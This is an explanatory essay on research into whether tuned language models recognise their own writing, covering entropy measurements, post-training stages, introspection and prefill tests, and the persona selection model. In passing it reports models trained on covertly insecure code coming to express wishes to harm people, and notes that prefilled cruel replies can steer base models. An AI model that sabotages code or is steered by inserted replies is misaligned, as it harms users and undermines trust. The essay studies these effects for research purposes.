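
| Next word | Unsure model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
| "pizza" | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| "haggis" | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| "sushi" | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| "honey" | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Entropy | 1.39 nats | 0.17 nats |

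Entropy describes a prediction before the next token appears. Once it has appeared, its surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the next word is "haggis", the surprise is 1.39 nats for the unsure model and 4.6 nats for the confident one.

When the tuned Llama-3.1-70B read its own chat answers, its median entropy was 0.02 nats, roughly that of a prediction giving one token a 99.7% probability. On ordinary web pages without a chat template, the median was 1.74 nats, equivalent to choosing among nearly six equally likely tokens. But the two sets of text differ in writer, subject and format, so this comparison can't show that Llama recognizes its own text.

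### Reading answers from five models

A better test kept the questions the same. G. and Lindsey had tuned versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, answer 20 questions such as "How do airplanes stay in the sky?" They then ran Llama on each answer in three formats (as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn, and with no chat template) and averaged its entropy over the tokens.

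The tuned Llama was more confident on its own answers than on other writers' answers in every format, and the gap was largest when the answers were in the assistant's turn. Placing an answer in the assistant's turn also lowered the model's entropy, whoever had written it. The base Llama's entropy on the same texts was nearly the same for all five writers and varied only modestly with the format.

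G. and Lindsey tested whether Llama's answers were simply more predictable than the others by having each of the five tuned models read every model's answers. Each model was most confident on its own answers, whereas all five should have been most confident on Llama's if those were simply easier to predict.

Tuned models with about 2 billion parameters were no more confident on their own answers than on other models' answers, but the difference grew with model size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. According to the paper's abstract, on-policy entropy is three to four times lower than off-policy entropy "across model families and size classes", but that can't describe how well the smallest models recognize their own answers.

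The effect extended beyond the usual Assistant persona. When a system prompt told all five models to speak as pirates, each was still most confident on its own pirate text. Within Llama, entropy was lower when the same persona wrote and read a text, and lowest when that persona was the default Assistant. This pattern was much weaker in the base model.

The comparison with base Llama is flawed, however, because the base model read answers written by the tuned Llama and so had no text of its own to recognize.

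### The stages of post-training

G. and Lindsey avoided that problem by using OLMo-3 32B, whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training. The stages were, in order, pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each checkpoint read its own answers and those of the five other models.

| Checkpoint | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text in the user's turn or without a template |
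|---|---|---|
| Base | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy than on others' text | Higher entropy than on others' text |
| After preference training | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a slightly wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

The result for supervised fine-tuning is the most surprising, because at that stage a model imitates answers from a dataset and never trains on text it has just produced. Preference training, in this form, also uses a fixed set of answers. A model can therefore start to treat its own text differently without any training on that text. G. and Lindsey suggest a feedback loop in which training on assistant turns makes the model more confident there, so its own answers contain few surprising tokens, and reading few surprising tokens makes it more confident still.

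The lack of an effect in the base model is harder to interpret. All five comparison models were tuned and wrote polished answers, whereas a base model without a dialogue prompt may stray from the question. If straying text is harder to predict, that could cancel out a small advantage the base model has in predicting its own writing.

Another kind of self-monitoring also appears during post-training, but later. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a test in which researchers add the activation pattern for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and ask whether it detects an "injected thought". The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported one in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without, so its answers didn't indicate whether a concept had been injected. The related OLMo-3.1-32B also raised many false alarms as a base model. After supervised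 fine-tuning, it reported injected thoughts 11.5 percentage points less often in trials with an injection than in trials without. After preference training, it reported them 9.8 points more often in trials with an injection, with almost no false alarms. Applying preference training directly to the base model produced a similar difference of 8.4 points.

These experiments gave the base models only the plain labels "User:" and "Assistant:". That format includes no examples of the assistant answering "no", and a model that can't predict how the character would answer may say yes about as often with an injection as without. A prompt with several sample trials, some ending in "no", would be a fairer test of what the base model can detect.

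### How unsurprising text builds confidence

Part of the effect on entropy exists before post-training. G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama continue web pages at several temperatures. At temperature 1, its entropy stayed roughly level. At lower temperatures, where sampling mostly selects likely tokens, entropy fell as the text grew longer. A base model's predictions evidently become more certain when the text keeps matching them. This may also help explain why prompted base models looked steady in the URIAL tests, which used temperature 0.

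To measure the effect of a single token, the researchers took a context where the model's entropy was H, appended a token with surprise S, and recorded the new entropy H′. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β.

A token drawn from the model's own prediction has an average surprise of H, so S − H measures how much more surprising a token is than an average draw from that prediction. The slope a was similar for the tuned Llama in a chat and for both the tuned and base Llama on web text. The constant β was near zero for both models on web text, but strongly negative for the tuned Llama in the chat.

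Suppose, for example, that a is 0.1, the entropy is 1 nat, and the next token has a surprise of 3 nats. On web text, with β at zero, entropy rises to 1.2 nats. In a chat, with β at −0.3, entropy falls to 0.9 nats, so the model becomes more certain after a token that should have made it less certain.

This could reflect a special mode for speaking as the assistant, but it could also reflect where the measurements were taken. The chat contexts all ended where the answer begins, while the web contexts were passages of running text. Most of an answer is still undetermined at its start, and a single word can settle much of it. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) found that uncertainty usually falls as an answer proceeds, in both base and tuned models. Repeating the measurement in the middle of answers would show how much of β comes from the chat format.

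Surprise appears to play a causal role. When G. and Lindsey pushed the tuned Llama's activations towards the pattern that represents a surprising token, its next prediction became less certain, and the opposite push made it more certain. They also found that the tuned model represents surprise and entropy in its own replies along directions nearly perpendicular to those it uses for a small Qwen model's replies, even with the chat format unchanged. The network therefore separates the two kinds of text, but it could be doing so by style, without representing either as its own.

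### Settling on a topic before answering

If a model treats an answer as its own action, it might also plan the answer. G. and Lindsey gave both versions of Llama eight open-ended requests, including "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each at temperature 1. For every request, the tuned model's answers covered fewer topics, and a larger share of them were about the most common topic.

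Repetition alone doesn't show when the model settles on its favorite, since it could reach the same food every time without having planned to. To test the timing, the researchers used prefilling, which means they started the assistant's answer with "Haggis is" and let the model continue. After the request "Describe haggis", this opening matches what the model was already going to describe. After the open request, it probably replaces some other food that the tuned model was about to name. In all eight subjects, the tuned model was less certain over the rest of the answer when the prefill followed the open request than when it followed the specific one. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because naming a food narrowed a wide range of possible continuations.

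The tuned model's result is consistent with it having planned its answer before writing the first word. But the prefill "Haggis is" may have made Llama less certain because of its unexpected phrasing as well as the unexpected food. A sample answer in the paper to a similar open request begins "The concept I've chosen to explain is", whereas this prefill names the food without introducing it as a choice. Starting the answer with "The food I've chosen is haggis" would keep the usual phrasing and change only the choice.

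### Claiming and disclaiming a text

Tuned models can also report that someone else wrote part of an answer. G. and Lindsey told Llama there was a 50% chance that the opening of its answer would be prefilled, then asked it to answer a question and judge whether the opening was its own. In the five subjects where it reliably flagged short prefills, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99.

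They then replaced the model's stored internal results for the user's open request with those for the specific one, as if the user had asked for haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. When Llama had answered the open request freely, the same replacement could make it disown its answer, which no longer matched the stored request. The replacement worked in both cases even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began its analysis. So the model seems to reach its verdict by comparing the answer with what the user's message led it to expect, and to make that comparison only when needed.

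This comparison did not use the surprise signal. When G. and Lindsey changed only the part of the activations that represents surprise and entropy, the model's judgment of authorship stayed the same, but changing the rest of the activations reversed it. Confidence in the next token and stated judgments of authorship therefore rely on different mechanisms, and low entropy alone is not evidence that a model has identified text as its own.

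In a related experiment with Claude Opus 4.1, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey forced the model's reply to be a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the concept of bread to the model's activations before the reply, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the concept after the reply did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, and not only on whether the word looked out of place. However, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that newer models detect tampering with their replies only some of the time, and partly through superficial clues.

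Prefills matter for prompted base models because they make up most of a dialogue prompt. In Anthropic's fourteen conversations, people wrote all of the assistant's lines. If a base model cannot distinguish those lines from its own, it will continue smoothly from them, which helps the prompt work. But it would continue just as smoothly from a cruel reply that a user had inserted.

In an older study, *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) asked models directly about authorship. They found that the tuned Llama could reliably tell its own writing from a person's, but the base Llama could not. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct about one-sentence summaries and other short texts. The table gives the average probability that it claimed a text as its own.

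| Text | Probability of claiming it |
|---|---|
| Its own summaries, at temperatures up to 1 | 0.85–0.88 |
| Summaries by a base model | Similarly high |
| Its own summaries, written as a librarian | 0.89 |
| Its own summaries, written as a pirate | 0.05 |
| Summaries by people | Near 0 |
| Famous texts it had memorized | Near 0 |

Llama wrote both the librarian's and the pirate's summaries, but identified only the librarian's as its own. It also wrongly identified a base model's summaries as its own. Llama seems to be judging whether a text sounds like something the Assistant would write, rather than whether it produced the text. The memorized texts again show that Llama can predict a text confidently without identifying it as its own. Its entropy on the Declaration of Independence was very low, yet it correctly identified the text as not its own.

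### Post-training as refinement of a character

The persona selection model that Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026 can explain much of this without assuming a new relation between the model and the Assistant. It starts from the claim that pretraining teaches a model many personas, along with a range of guesses about what the character who answers in a user-and-assistant dialogue is like. Without more evidence, a base model allows that this character could be helpful, rude or manipulative.

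Each helpful answer in the post-training data is evidence for the helpful versions of the Assistant, much as the polite transcript favored the courteous helper in the earlier example, but post-training changes the network's weights. Training leaves a range of possible Assistants, so the conversation and chance still affect which one answers. Asking what the Assistant would do helps predict what the system will do. In a shorter summary, Marks and colleagues call a base model's performance of the Assistant "pure roleplay" and describe post-training as refining that character without "fundamentally changing its nature".

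The best evidence comes from models that learn more than their training examples contain. Models trained to write code with security holes that users hadn't requested went on to express wishes to harm people. This makes sense if the training examples are evidence about a character, because someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious. Training on the same code does not have this effect when the users in the examples ask for insecure code. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states.

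In the discussion under Marks and colleagues' post, one reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so a model that stayed friendly after such training would also have fit the theory. One of the post's writers replied that the insecure examples looked deliberate and that the bird names were hard to explain any other way. The reader accepted that the bird names were a harder case, but still wanted the theory to yield surprising predictions in advance. That is a reasonable demand, and self-recognition is a good area for such predictions.

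Under the persona selection model, spotting an inserted sentence could be a skill learned in post-training. Marks and colleagues expect post-training to teach new skills, such as the exact syntax for using a developer's tools, and describe this as the model learning that the Assistant has the skill. The lower entropy fits the theory less well, because it is a property of the network's predictions and not something the Assistant does.

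Marks and colleagues also report cases where training affected text outside the Assistant's turn. In one, a user says they will flip a coin and ask the Assistant to solve a dice problem if it lands heads, or to write a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The user's message breaks off at "it came up". Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, it generally favored the outcome that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model rated the two outcomes about equally likely. Because this text is in the user's turn, a change confined to the Assistant's character would not have produced the result.

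Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, that the network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or that it may have learned to predict stories that turn out the way the Assistant would like. They don't think the evidence settles which is right. They also cite research that found internal features specific to tuned models, although in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. Both findings count against the strictest version of the theory, in which a tuned model still only predicts text.

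### The case for enaction

G. and Lindsey propose that post-training moves a model from simulation, where it predicts the Assistant's lines from outside, towards "enaction", where it treats those lines as its own actions, which will determine part of what it reads next.

They argue that a model's predictions never become its input during pretraining. Since the model cannot affect the text, recognizing its own output would not help it predict. This describes pretraining accurately and explains why nobody should expect a base model to have this ability.

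Post-training then usually trains the model only on the assistant's turns, and often favors answers for their quality rather than their likelihood as text. This is also uncontroversial, but the persona selection model can account for it too. On that theory, intensive training on one character gives the model a more detailed and more certain picture of that character.

G. and Lindsey argue that a model in the Assistant's position could benefit from knowing when it is the one acting. It could then follow a plan and make its predictions more definite, so that random sampling introduces fewer errors. But this benefit could shape the model only if the model's own output affected its results during training. Supervised fine-tuning provides no such feedback, yet OLMo already treated its own text differently after it. Reinforcement learning does provide that feedback, but it only modestly widened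 the gap. G. and Lindsey acknowledge that they can't fully explain this, and it is the weakest part of their argument.

Familiarity is a simpler explanation. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on many thousands of answers in a particular style, and the model then writes in that style. Its own answers therefore resemble its training data more closely than Gemma's or Qwen's do, and models are more confident on text like this. Familiarity would also explain why OLMo's advantage first appeared only in the assistant's turn, where all the training answers had been. It explains less well why preference training extended the advantage to the other formats. G. and Lindsey accept that familiarity contributes.

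Researchers could separate familiarity from authorship by having a tuned model read answers that came from the same source as its fine-tuning data but were left out of training. If the model is as confident on those as on its own answers, familiarity is enough to explain the effect, but if it is more confident on its own, something else is involved.

### What a dialogue prompt might change

No one has tested either reading on a properly prompted base model. G. and Lindsey did not give their base models a long dialogue prompt, so little in the context led those models to settle on the Assistant. The missing prompt could explain some of the difference they attribute to training.

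Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a prompt could reproduce at least the general rise in confidence. They measure a "branching factor", the effective number of choices at each token, calculated as e raised to the average entropy. Post-training lowered it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. But when they gave base models a short opening in the style of a tuned model, the branching factor also dropped quickly. They conclude that post-training mainly steers a model toward confident continuations that the base model can already produce. This supports the persona selection model's account of confidence, but they didn't test the question relevant to enaction, whether a model treats its own text differently from anyone else's.

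A prompt may also not match the full effect. In the retests of URIAL, the prompt's influence faded after the first few tokens of an answer, so a prompted model might start with a tuned model's confidence and then lose it.

A direct test would use two base models from different developers, each with at least 30 billion parameters, since even tuned models show little of this effect when they are small. Both would get the same fourteen conversations as a prompt and answer the same questions, and each would then read both sets of answers in the assistant's turn. If each model were more confident on its own answers, a well-established character would be enough to produce the effect, and the earlier results for base models would be partly due to the missing prompt. If both models answered as steady assistants but read the two sets with equal confidence, that would greatly strengthen the case that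 post-training adds something beyond the character. The comparison with unused fine-tuning answers would still be needed to show whether the addition is recognition or familiarity.
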